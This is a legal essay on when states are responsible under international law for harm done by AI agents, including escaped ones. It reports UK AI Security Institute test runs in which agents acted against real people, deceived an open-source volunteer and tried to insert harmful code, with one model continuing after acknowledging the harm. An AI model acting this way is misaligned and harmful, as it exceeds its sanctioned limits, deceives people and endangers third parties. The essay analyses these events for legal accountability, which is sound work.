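# When a State Is Responsible for Harm Caused by an AI System It Hosted

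## What makes a state responsible for harm to another state?

State responsibility is the part of international law that applies when a state breaks an obligation it owes to others. Its rules cover when a wrong counts as the state's own, what the state then owes, and what an injured state may do in return. It is separate from ordinary lawsuits. For example, a hospital that loses its records because of a foreign firm's software may sue the firm in a national court. State responsibility concerns whether the firm's government has also wronged the hospital's country, and often it has not.

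The question now arises for artificial intelligence because private firms build AI agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line to carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. An agent escapes when it acts outside the technical or instructed limits its operator set, including on computers it was not allowed to reach. The host state is the state on whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, someone develops or runs the system.

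In a hypothetical case, a private laboratory in state A trains an AI agent. The government of A neither owns the laboratory nor commissioned the work. During a trial, the agent gets out of its test environment, a closed set of computers meant to keep it off the internet, and disables a hospital network in state B. Nobody at the laboratory wanted this, and no official in A knew of it until B's ambassador telephoned. Is A responsible for the harm to B?

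### The ILC Articles

Lawyers usually begin with the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), or the ILC Articles. The UN General Assembly elects the Commission's legal experts to codify international law and propose its development. The Commission's online guide, *State responsibility*, lists 33 reports on the subject from 1956 to 2001, by five successive special rapporteurs (the members who lead a topic). The early reports dealt largely with injuries to foreigners, including what states owe them in matters such as expropriation and broken contracts. Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who took over in the 1960s, set those duties aside and worked on the general rules that apply whichever duty a state breaches.

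The ILC Articles are not a treaty. The General Assembly took note of the International Law Commission's text in resolution 56/83 of 12 December 2001 and has repeatedly put off deciding whether to turn it into a convention. The binding rules here come from customary international law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Courts cite the ILC Articles as evidence of what custom requires. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, did so before the text was final. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, its 1997 judgment on a dam project on the Danube, it referred to a 1976 draft to support the point that a state can be responsible whatever the nature of the obligation it breaks. In 1999 it described as customary the rule that the conduct of a state's organs is the state's conduct, again referring to the Commission's draft. The Commission then quoted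 the Court in its 2001 commentary to confirm that rule.

In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) remarks that a community of international lawyers, rather than states, has arguably created the modern law of state responsibility. This criticism has some force against the more inventive provisions of the ILC Articles, but little against the first two, because tribunals were applying their substance a century earlier. Seven awards of 1901, on claims by Italians living in Peru, already treated a state's responsibility for violations by its agents as a universally recognised principle.

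### Attribution and breach

Under Article 1, "Every internationally wrongful act of a State entails the international responsibility of ..." Responsibility here means new legal relations. The responsible state must stop the wrong and repair the injury. The injured state may in some circumstances take countermeasures, which are non-forcible acts that would otherwise be unlawful and are meant to make the responsible state comply.

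Article 2 defines a wrongful act as an action or omission that "is attributable to the State under international law" and "constitutes a breach of an international obligation of the State". Attribution means legally treating the conduct of a person or body as the conduct of a state. It is needed because a state can act, or fail to act, only through others. The International Law Commission described these others as "a human being or group", a phrase written before software could choose its own next step. A state breaches an obligation when its conduct does not match what the obligation requires.

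Each condition can hold without the other. A government laboratory that tests an agent safely performs an act of the state but breaks no rule, while a private hacker can do terrible damage abroad without any state being involved. In the 1980 *Tehran Hostages* case, on the seizure of the United States embassy in Iran, the ICJ first asked how far the acts were Iran's, then whether they were compatible with Iran's obligations. B would likewise have to address whether disabling the hospitals was A's conduct and, if so, which of A's obligations it broke.

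Some lawyers have wanted further conditions, chiefly damage to another state or fault by the responsible one. The Commission adopted neither as a general requirement, because whether either is needed depends on the duty. A state that has agreed by treaty to enact a uniform law breaches the treaty by not enacting it, even if no other party can show a loss. Genocide requires intent by definition, while other duties require only a certain degree of care. If a duty has no mental element, only the state's act matters. The commentary's paragraph on intention was a late addition, since a draft dated 16 July (International Law Commission, 2001) does not contain it.

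*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article on how existing international law applies to AI agents, says that state responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harms, whereas agents may act unpredictably. Foreseeability matters for duties to take care, since a state cannot guard against harm that nobody could have foreseen, but it is not a condition of responsibility in general. Suppose a ministry in A ran the agent, and the agent's conduct counted as A's and broke a duty that did not depend on foreseeability. A could not defend itself under Article 2 by showing that nobody had expected the agent's behaviour. It would have to rely on the narrow excuses elsewhere in the ILC Articles, such as force majeure, which covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance materially impossible.

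Under Article 3, international law alone determines whether an act is internationally wrongful, so A could not defend the laboratory's test by proving that its statutes permitted it. When Germany refused the steamship *Wimbledon* passage through the Kiel Canal, it pleaded its neutrality orders. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held in 1923 that such orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. Article 3 also means that a test that broke A's statutes would not, for that reason alone, be a wrong against B.

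### The state's own act, or its failure to prevent

Attribution is an obstacle to B's claim because the laboratory is a private company. International law does not attribute to a state everything its citizens and companies do, though in theory it could. The International Law Commission gives two reasons: responsibility should attach to the state as an organisation, and people who act on their own account are autonomous. As a general rule, a state is therefore responsible only for the conduct of its organs (any person or body that forms part of its organisation) and of others who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. The laboratory's conduct is not attributable to A merely because the laboratory has its seat and pays tax there. A causal link is not enough either. The agent might never have existed without A's universities and cheap electricity, but attribution depends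 on legal criteria that causation alone does not satisfy.

Without a special undertaking, a state is not responsible for what others do unless an exception in the ILC Articles applies. The exceptions include a company that exercises governmental authority and one that acts on a state's instructions, and each has its own test. Just Security says the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". That describes ordinary commercial agents well enough, but it is too broad for an agent that a ministry runs, or that a company runs on a ministry's orders.

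Alternatively, B can accept that the laboratory's conduct was not A's and complain about what A itself failed to do. For example, A's regulator may never have inspected the laboratory, or an official may have read a warning and not acted on it. Omissions count as conduct, and according to the Commission, states have been held to account for them at least as often as for positive acts. The regulator's failures would count as A's even if the regulator were independent of the government or belonged to a province, because international law treats a state and all its organs as a unit.

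The idea that a state can be responsible for failing to prevent harm is an old one. In 1923 assassins on Greek territory killed the Italian chairman and several members of an international commission marking the border between Greece and Albania. Jurists consulted by the League of Nations said that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it "has neglected to take all reasonable measures" to prevent it and to pursue, arrest and try the criminal. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that damaged British warships. The court did not need to find that Albania had laid the mines, because Albania knew, or must have known, that they were there and warned nobody.

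In *Tehran Hostages*, the ICJ found both kinds of responsibility at different stages of the same event. Militants seized the US embassy in November 1979. The Court did not regard the seizure as Iran's act, but it found Iran responsible because the authorities had failed to take appropriate steps to protect the building and its staff or to end the occupation. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities endorsed the policy. The Court held that these decisions made the continuing occupation and the detention of the hostages acts of the Iranian state.

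The distinction changes what B accuses A of. If the agent's conduct counts as A's, A itself disabled the hospitals. If A only failed to prevent the attack, its wrong is that failure, and B has to identify a duty that required A to act and that bound A at the time.

### Where the duty comes from

The ILC Articles do not supply the obligation that a state must breach to be responsible. Lawyers call the rules that set out what a state must or must not do primary rules. Secondary rules determine whether a breach has occurred, whose breach it is and what follows from it. The Commission confined itself mainly to secondary rules, since codifying the primary ones would have meant restating most of international law. Deciding whether A has wronged B therefore also requires a primary rule from a treaty, custom or some other source of obligation. For a state's own use of agents, Just Security points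 to the duties to respect other states' sovereignty and not to interfere coercively in their affairs. For agents that others develop or deploy on a state's territory, it says that international law "arguably" imposes a duty to exercise care, so B's claim may depend largely on whether that duty exists.

The duty of care here is one of due diligence, which requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm by others within its reach. Due diligence is conventionally understood as a primary rule, a view Mackenzie-Gray Scott challenges. The Commission discussed it while drafting the ILC Articles, but the final text has no provision on it. He proposes that it could also exist as a secondary rule, and notes in support that the Commission built several of its other provisions out of primary rules. On the conventional view, B must first find a rule that requires diligence from A in this field,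 whereas on his view a lack of diligence could be a general ground for holding states responsible in connection with the conduct of private actors. He offers this as a direction for future practice, however, and a claim that B brought today would have to start from a primary rule.

If B finds an obligation that A owed it, the kind of obligation still matters. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a particular outcome, so A would be in breach if the hospitals went down, whatever it had done beforehand. An obligation of conduct requires a state to make proper efforts, so A could meet it even if the harm still happened. Whether A did so would depend on its behaviour before and during the escape, including whether it had rules for such tests, whether anyone enforced them, and what officials did once they knew. The standard of due diligence determines how much effort is enough.

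An obligation can combine conduct and result. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges its parties to take steps, within their available resources, towards the full realisation of the rights it protects. According to the published UN record, a speaker in the International Law Commission's 1999 debate called this a delicate mix of conduct and result. It can also be unclear when an obligation is broken. Suppose state A does not control what its laboratories do and, by luck, no agent ever escapes. The Commission gives no general answer to whether A has broken a duty to prevent harm. Some obligations are broken as soon as the state fails to act and others only when a further event occurs, so the answer depends on the wording of the particular obligation.

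### Wrongs and lawful risks

The laboratory's conduct may not be attributable to A, and A's regulators may have met every duty they had, even though the hospital network is down and patients have been harmed. In that case, A is not responsible under the ILC Articles, because responsibility in this sense arises only from conduct that breaches an international obligation.

It can seem unfair for a state to profit from a risky industry while its neighbours bear the accidents, and international law does sometimes require payment for harm that no wrongful act has caused. Lawyers call this liability, to distinguish it from responsibility. The International Law Commission treated the two as separate projects, and its 2001 report covers state responsibility in its fourth chapter and "injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law" in its fifth. A familiar example of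 liability is compensation for property that a state lawfully takes for a public purpose. The obligation to pay is itself a primary rule, so the state commits a wrong only if it refuses to pay. B could recover on this basis only if a rule obliged A to compensate for accidents of this kind, and the ILC Articles do not contain one.

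## When is an AI system's behaviour the act of the state that runs it?

Suppose that A's interior ministry, rather than a private laboratory, was running the agent that disabled B's hospitals. Ministry staff set it a task, gave it a computer and left it to work, and it escaped its test environment as before. A can no longer argue that a private company caused the harm on its own account, but it may still argue that no official did, because the agent chose every step that led to the hospitals. Article 4 of the ILC Articles, on state organs, and Article 7, on organs that exceed their authority, both bear on that argument. Much also depends on how the law treats the relation between a machine and the people who start it.

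### State organs

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the state's own, whether the organ passes laws, runs hospitals or judges disputes, and "whatever position it holds in the organization of the State". A junior interior ministry technician's official acts are attributed to the state just as the minister's are. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, commercial dealings count too, so a ministry that uses an AI agent to negotiate with foreign suppliers is still acting as the state.

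A state's own law usually shows which bodies are its organs. If that were the only test, a government could set up a nominally independent institute to run AI agents and then disown the results. The ICJ prevents this in extreme cases by equating a body with a state organ if it depends heavily enough on the state. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the Court considered whether the contras, a rebel force fighting Nicaragua's government, depended on the United States to that degree. The United States had trained, armed and paid them, but the Court did not find enough evidence that they did.

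In the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007, the Court called the standard "complete dependence". A body that meets it is a de facto organ because it is merely the state's instrument. Bosnian Serb forces carried out the massacre at Srebrenica after years of receiving Yugoslav money and supplies. But their leaders had sometimes disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, and the Court held that they had a limited but real margin of independence, so their army was not a de facto organ of Yugoslavia.

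An AI agent run by a ministry would pass this test more easily than a rebel army, since the ministry gives it its computing power, passwords and task. But the Court framed the test for persons, groups and entities, to catch states that hide behind bodies whose independence is a fiction. When the ministry's own staff run the software, the test isn't needed, because the staff are already state organs. The test matters for an institute that runs agents on a government's behalf, but it adds little about the agents themselves. If a body fails the test, its conduct may still be attributed to the state under Articles 5, 8 or 11, which cover delegated authority, state direction and later adoption.

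### Organs that exceed their orders

A might reply that the ministry had forbidden the agent to leave the test environment. This defence fails for human officials, because under Article 7 the conduct of an organ acting in its official capacity is an act of the state even if the organ "exceeds its authority or contravenes instructions".

The rule grew out of cases about soldiers. In 1880 Mexican troops went to protect three Americans from a mob but joined the attack instead, and all three Americans died. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in the *Youmans* case of 1926. It reasoned that soldiers who loot or kill are always disobeying some rule, so a state that could plead their disobedience would never be responsible for them. The *Caire* case of 1929 concerned two Mexican officers who shot a Frenchman after failing to extort money from him. Mexico was responsible because they had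 acted under cover of their rank and used means their position gave them.

Article 7 applies directly to some AI cases. If a ministry researcher connects the agent to the internet against the ministry's rules, State A is responsible for that act because the researcher did it at work. If an employee copies the model at home and uses it to steal from a neighbour, the employee is acting privately, and State A is not responsible for the theft under this rule.

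The case is harder when every official follows the rules and only the AI agent departs from its instructions. Article 7 refers to an organ, or to a person or entity empowered to exercise governmental authority, and here no official has disobeyed. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, suggests that Article 7 could become relevant if the law came to see an advanced system as itself an agent under the state's direction or control, within Article 8. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, replies that Article 7 works only with Articles 4 to 6 and so cannot extend Article 8, and the wording of Article 7 supports her.

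This does not mean that the ministry's ban protects A. Article 7 addresses the objection that a person chose to depart from their orders. If the agent is only equipment, the ban is a setting that did not work, and Article 4 already covers the officials who relied on it. The reasoning in *Youmans* supports the same conclusion. If breaching a written limit meant that an agent's conduct was not the state's, a government could write strict limits, enforce none of them, and avoid responsibility for every harmful run.

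### Who acts when a machine acts?

Boutin accepts the Commission's premise that a state acts only through human beings. On her account, a state is responsible only if the harm originates in human conduct and that conduct is causally linked to the breach. It can be hard to identify whose conduct that is, and her answer depends on how the system works.

If a soldier uses image recognition as an aid while also watching the scene, the soldier's own conduct links the system's behaviour to the state. The operator of an air-defence battery in automatic mode may be able to abort an attack but has little time and information to decide, so Boutin looks instead to the commanders or politicians who chose to deploy the battery and set the limits within which it fires. Software that recommends targets falls in between. Its operator formally decides but may be unable to check the recommendation meaningfully,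 so the decision to adopt the software may be the stronger ground for attributing its behaviour to the state.

She then considers a future system with independent agency, whose behaviour might have only a vague and weak link to any human conduct. She raises Article 8 for this case, along with the objection that applying it treats software as a subject in its own right and so supports the idea of legal personality for machines. She would rather preserve a role for people. She concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states, although the relevant human conduct may shift from that of the operator to that of whoever decided to deploy the system.

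Gaeta reaches the same result more directly, without requiring a causal link at all. Roberto Ago, whose reports underlie the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has nothing to do with natural causality. It depends on whether people were performing a function of the state. If soldiers launch a weapon, the attack is their state's, even if the weapon selected the wrong target through a process nobody can explain. Gaeta argues that such systems remain tools of the user, however autonomous they become.

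She also finds an inconsistency in Boutin's scheme. If the decision to deploy is a sufficient cause when an air-defence battery fires by itself, it is hard to see why the same decision is not sufficient when the system is more independent. This objection seems right. Boutin could answer that the causal chain weakens gradually, but she would then need to say where it breaks, and the ILC Articles do not specify such a point.

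Gaeta is writing about war, where the user has deliberately launched an attack and the law regulates attacks. The Commission's treatment of stray aircraft suggests that the argument also applies to a ministry that tests a software agent and has not launched anything at B. When storms or mechanical damage force a state's aircraft into foreign airspace, the commentary discusses whether force majeure excuses the intrusion. That question would arise only if the flight was already the act of the state, even though no one on board chose the route.

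Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, agrees that existing law is sufficient. She argues that the commander is an organ of the state, so the commander's decision to field the weapon is the state's act, and neither a causal link nor culpability has to be proved. But she proposes an addition for weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation, which no weapon can yet do. The state would be responsible for such a weapon as its agent, on the same terms as for an organ. She draws on the ICJ's 1949 advisory opinion on injuries suffered in the service of the United Nations, which defined an agent of the organisation as "any person through whom it acts". Samuli Haataja, writing on autonomous cyber operations, also reasons by analogy with agents and organs. Guarino, whom Gaeta criticises, suggested in 2013 that states recognise autonomous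 programs as their agents and mark them as civil or military with signatures or watermarks in the code.

Pacholska says that her proposal is for law that states might make, and that the 1949 definition was written with human agents in mind. She makes it because she thinks it unfair for a commander to face military justice when a properly reviewed weapon malfunctions in conditions like those in which it was tested. But a state can be responsible for a commander's decision without anyone punishing the commander, as her own account of an objective regime implies, so fairness to the commander does not require treating the machine as an agent.

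Other lawyers doubt that a state can be responsible for the conduct of a truly autonomous system. Jaemin Lee is among them, and Pacholska cites J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel, who denied in 2016 that fully autonomous machines' conduct could be attributed to states without direct and effective control over it. The control argument applies the wrong rule. International law requires control over particular conduct when a state is said to have directed a private group, but not when the conduct is that of a state organ. Mexico was responsible in *Youmans* even though it had no effective control over the soldiers when they opened fire.

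### After the system has escaped

The doubt about autonomy is stronger once a system has left the state's computers. While the interior ministry's agent is still running on the ministry's machines with the ministry's passwords, its intrusion into B's hospitals is A's act, carried out with A's own equipment. The instrument argument applies even if the agent has broken through a technical barrier, because the ministry is still operating it.

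Now suppose that the agent copies itself to rented servers abroad, pays for them with money it has obtained, and attacks the hospitals six months later, after the ministry has closed the project. It no longer acts for the ministry or depends on it. Calling it A's tool would only describe its origin, which is not enough to attribute its conduct to A.

Article 102 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea contains a comparable rule. It treats piracy by a warship whose crew has mutinied and taken control as if a private ship had committed it. The comparison is imperfect, since the rule covers only piracy and mutineers, unlike an AI system, can be tried in court. Still, it shows that what a state's equipment does can stop counting as the state's act once the state has truly lost control of it.

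Treating the system as an agent or organ of A by analogy does not help B much here. An organ's conduct is attributed to the state only if the organ acts in that capacity, a test that separates a person's official acts from private ones. An AI system has no private acts, so the test would either attribute everything it does to A or need a new meaning. B can argue more strongly from what A's officials did and failed to do. Releasing the system, ignoring warnings and failing to shut it down are A's conduct, however independent the system has become.

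### Intent and mistake

Attribution does not depend on anyone having meant the harm, but some obligations can be breached only with intent, and lawyers disagree about which. One disputed case is the principle of distinction, which requires parties to an armed conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and direct attacks only at military targets.

Pacholska tests the rule with an imaginary base defended by an automated gun. Villagers fleeing an attack approach at night, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to light and audio warnings. In one version, human sentries confirm that the group looks hostile and the commander authorises fire. If the commander took every feasible precaution, Pacholska considers it defensible to say that this honest and reasonable mistake did not break the rule. She cites the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which in 2005 looked for an intention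 to target civilians, and official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. In the other version, the gun fires without human approval, and the state has broken the rule because no one did what was feasible to verify the target. Gaeta is stricter, holding that honest mistakes do not affect whether a state has violated many of these rules, including the ban on attacking civilians.

Whether the AI agent is treated as A's instrument or as a kind of organ could change the result when a rule requires intent. If it is an instrument, the relevant intent is that of A's officials, who had none if they expected a harmless test. If it is a kind of organ, B might argue that the system's own intent to disable the hospitals is enough. There is no settled method for establishing that a system had such an intent, and Pacholska does not claim that her proposal would give machines moral agency.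 This is a further reason not to use the organ analogy in disputes where intent matters.

The ILC Articles list six circumstances that preclude wrongfulness: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Mistake is not one of them, so a state that pleads mistake must show either that the particular obligation allows for it or that the facts fit one of the six.

### Malfunction and force majeure

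The only realistic defence for a malfunction is force majeure under Article 23. An irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control must make it materially impossible for the state to meet its obligation, not just difficult or expensive. Under the commentary, an unforeseen event must be one that the state neither foresaw nor could easily have foreseen.

Pacholska notes that lawyers usually regard a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, and distinguish it from a failure of design. Most escapes are closer to design failures. An agent that leaves its test environment because doing so helps it finish its task is pursuing the objective it was given, by a route that its operators failed to close off. Gaeta, writing about weapons that strike unintended targets, doubts that a state could easily meet Article 23's conditions for force majeure.

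Article 23 also has two exclusions. A state cannot plead force majeure if the situation is due to its own conduct, alone or together with other factors, or if it has assumed the risk of the situation occurring. According to the commentary, an assumption of risk must be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the state owes the obligation. B could therefore rely on the second exclusion if A had accepted the risk of accidents from its AI tests in a treaty, but not merely because A's ministry knew that testing a powerful agent might go wrong or recorded that risk in its internal register.

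The exclusion for the state's own conduct is more useful to B. It applies only if the situation is due to what A did, so some contribution by A is not enough. B could easily argue this if A gave the agent internet access and switched off its safeguards. A would have a better defence if a foreign intelligence service had secretly sabotaged a well-built test environment, since the loss of control would then have come from outside.

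### The British test runs of July 2026

Agents run by a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), have already acted against people outside a test. AISI evaluates advanced models and, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the July runs, AISI staff gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. They deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters for blocking dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full capabilities.

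AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs, accounted for 17. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was used in 35 runs. In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and deceived a volunteer in the attempt, but the volunteer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

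These figures are good evidence of how such an incident looks from inside a government, but they are not a general failure rate. The 19 actions came mostly from one sustained line of activity by one agent, some of the tasks were misconfigured, and the public cannot use the models in the form AISI tested.

Attribution is fairly easy in this case. AISI belongs to a ministry, so its staff are organs of the United Kingdom, and they chose the task, the models and the internet connection. It does not matter that American companies built the models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described AISI's incident and several others to Parliament in September. He wrote of them in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), "How it went about the task was decided by the agent alone." That may describe the runs accurately, but it would not be a defence under Article 4, because the agents were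 carrying out a government evaluation on government systems.

Article 7 adds little here. AISI says the models did not escape their sandbox (a closed test environment), because internet access was part of the design. No one had specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, so they went beyond the scope of the test without contravening an express instruction. AISI's staff had the authority to run the test.

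It is much more doubtful that the United Kingdom broke any obligation. Deceiving a software volunteer is not a use of force, nor is it a prohibited intervention, which requires coercing another state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Some of the agents' actions broke the terms of service of GitHub, which hosts the project, but those terms are a private contract.

The remaining possibility is a violation of another state's sovereignty, which does not always require harm. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ held that the Royal Navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters without consent, though the sweep injured nobody. But the navy was physically present in those waters, and states disagree about how sovereignty applies to conduct over the internet. In 2018 Britain's Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said that international law had no specific rule on sovereignty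 in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. In 2019 France's armed forces ministry took the opposite position, saying that a state breached French sovereignty if it carried out a cyberattack on French systems or produced digital effects on French territory.

Even on the French view, an attempt that a volunteer turned down is a weak basis for a claim. AISI acknowledges that some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances, but does not say in its published account which countries the affected people were in. On the known facts, the agents' conduct was probably attributable to the United Kingdom and probably not wrongful.

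The outcome might have been different if the volunteer had accepted the code and it had gone on to disable a hospital in France. France could then have pointed to a serious effect on its territory and to conduct attributable to the United Kingdom. It would have been hard for the United Kingdom to plead force majeure by calling the situation beyond its control. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced.

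A plea of mistake would not have been much stronger. AISI could not at first tell whether the agents had registered that their targets were real, and it later tested this. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier actions, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the evaluation. The model attacked as often as before. It would agree that an attack was harmful and then proceed, or wrongly conclude that the target was simulated. But the legally relevant mistake is the officials'. They had not expected an agent with internet access to use it against real people. They misjudged their own equipment, which is very different from a commander's reasonable error about who is approaching in the dark.

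The next state to run such a test will find it harder to claim it was surprised. AISI now advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, three US agencies published voluntary practices on 16 October for "control incidents", in which highly capable agents breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without anyone directing them to. The guidance does not bind other states, but under Article 23 it is evidence that an escape is now of an easily foreseeable kind.

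## When does a private AI company's system act for the state?

Governments run some AI agents themselves, as AISI did in July, but private companies build and operate most of the capable ones. The laboratory in the hospital case was such a company, and international law presumes that a company acts for itself. B can overcome that presumption by showing that A's law gave the company public powers (Article 5 of the ILC Articles), that the company acted on A's instructions or under A's direction or control (Article 8), or that A later acknowledged and adopted the company's conduct as its own (Article 11). Article 9, on people who take over public functions when government breaks down, has little to do with laboratories.

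### Companies with public powers

If A's law empowers a company "to exercise elements of the governmental authority", whatever the company does in that capacity is A's act under Article 5. The International Law Commission's examples include private security firms that guard prisoners and may discipline them, and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it arrests a passenger, but not when it sells a ticket.

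Whether a private AI company's system acts for the state does not depend on who owns the company's shares or whether ministers can give it orders. The German government, replying to a questionnaire before a 1930 codification conference, said that a state may police an area itself or leave the job to an autonomous body, and that its responsibility is the same either way.

The Commission declined to define governmental authority because views of what belongs to government vary with a society's history and traditions. It pointed to the content of the powers, how the law confers them, their purpose, and how far the company must account to the government for using them. A firm whose AI system decides visa applications under a statute exercises governmental authority on almost any view. Training a general-purpose model and selling access to it is not an exercise of that authority, even if A's government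 considers the model vital to the nation.

The law must also authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority. According to the commentary, it is not enough for a law to permit the conduct as part of the general regulation of the community, or to let citizens in general defend themselves. A company that breaks into an attacker's servers under a general right of self-help therefore acts for itself.

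An American programme announced in the summer of 2026 comes much closer to Article 5. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, a presidential memorandum directs officials to create a scheme under which authorised companies conduct surveillance and "cyber effects operations" against foreign criminal groups, under federal control and oversight. The memorandum does not exclude the use of AI agents. The scheme authorises companies to do work that ordinarily belongs to the police or the intelligence services. Even if a presidential memorandum is not a "law" that empowers anyone, as the United States might object, federal control over the operations would bring in Article 8.

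The memorandum also uses a looser test than the ILC Articles for deciding which foreign groups are private. Companies may target a group that commits cybercrime against American interests unless it is part of a foreign government or "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". Under the scheme, a group is presumed to have no government connection unless the intelligence agencies can show one. Under Article 8, however, a group can act for a state in a single operation while remaining private in everything else. An American company could therefore attack a group that was acting for another state in a particular operation.

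Article 5 has two advantages for the victim of an AI escape. First, B need not prove that A controlled the operation, because Article 5 applies even if the company has independent discretion. Second, under Article 7, the company's conduct is attributed to A even if the company exceeds its authority while exercising it. Suppose that A's law authorises a company to seize servers that criminals use, and the company's agent, while pursuing one of those servers, disables a hospital on the same network. The company has exceeded its powers, but its conduct is still attributed to A. However, few laboratories hold such powers, and in 2007 the ICJ left open whether the attribution rules other than Articles 4 and 8 reflect customary law, because it did not need those other rules to decide the case.

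### Instructions, direction or control

Under Article 8, a private person or group acts for the state if it is "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state in carrying out the conduct, whatever the nature of its work. The Commission had in mind auxiliaries whom a state recruits without enlisting them, and "volunteers" whom it sends to a neighbouring country. According to the commentary, a corporation can be in the same position.

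The words "instructions", "direction" and "control" are alternatives, so B needs to prove only one of them. Kubo Mačák, writing on cyber operations by non-state actors, argues that they are three separate standards. Courts have concentrated on control, and their disagreement over how much control is necessary goes back to litigation over the war in Nicaragua.

In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ held the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan ports and attacks on oil installations. Operatives paid by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) carried out these operations on its instructions, and American personnel planned and supported the raids. The contras also had American backing, but they chose many of their own actions. Nicaragua argued that American control over them made all their conduct, including abuses against civilians, the conduct of the United States.

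The Court disagreed, holding that even general control over a highly dependent force did not show that the United States had directed the abuses, which the contras could have committed without American control. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The CIA had also given the contras a manual on psychological operations in guerrilla warfare. The Court held that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by distributing the manual, but that the violations themselves were not American acts. Likewise, if A's intelligence service gave a laboratory a handbook of hacking techniques, A would be responsible for giving it but not, on that ground alone, for what the laboratory's agent did with it.

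The Yugoslavia tribunal, a criminal court the UN Security Council set up to try individuals, took a looser view in 1999. It was trying Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, for crimes against prisoners and civilians. Some charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. The Appeals Chamber saw no reason to require a high degree of control in every case. For individuals and loose groups, it still required specific instructions or public approval afterwards. For an organised armed group with a chain of command, it considered "overall control" sufficient. Under this test the state must help plan and supervise the group's military operations, as well as finance and equip it, but need not order the particular crime. The Chamber found that Yugoslavia had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army.

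Bosnia relied on the Yugoslavia tribunal's "overall control" test when it sued Serbia over the genocide at Srebrenica. The ICJ rejected the test for state responsibility. It noted that the tribunal had jurisdiction only over individuals, so it had not needed to decide when a state is responsible. The Court said the test might well be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but that a different test could apply to whether a state has committed a wrong. Its main objection was that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, meaning the conduct of people who act on its behalf. Overall control, it said, "stretches too far, almost to breaking point" the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and its responsibility.

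Bosnia also argued that control over the whole campaign should suffice in cases of genocide, because genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place. The Court replied that the rules of attribution do not change with the nature of the wrong unless states have agreed on a special rule. Likewise, the danger of AI does not by itself lower the threshold for attribution. States would need to agree on a special rule, such as a treaty making them responsible for the laboratories they host.

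The International Court of Justice found that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided to kill the men of Srebrenica without Belgrade's instructions or effective control. The judges voted thirteen to two that Serbia had not committed genocide, according to the summary of the Court's *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). Serbia had nevertheless broken the Genocide Convention by failing to prevent the murder of over 7,000 people (Morgan-Foster and Savoie, *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, 2007).

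The Court's argument from principle is partly circular, because the dispute was over which conduct is a state's own. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh, one of the two dissenters, argued instead that the effective control test does not suit international crimes that a state and a group commit with a common purpose (International Court of Justice, 2007). He considered overall control more appropriate for those crimes. His concern is understandable, since a government could otherwise leave its crimes to well-funded proxies and avoid giving detailed orders. But even his approach would not help B in the original case, because A and the laboratory may both want a better model, but neither wants a hospital to lose its network.

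B should expect a court to apply the effective control test. The ICJ has used it twice, and the International Law Commission's 2001 commentary takes the same approach to direction and control. Under this test, the state must have directed or controlled the specific operation, and the conduct must have been "an integral part of that operation".

### Companies the state owns, and people who go too far

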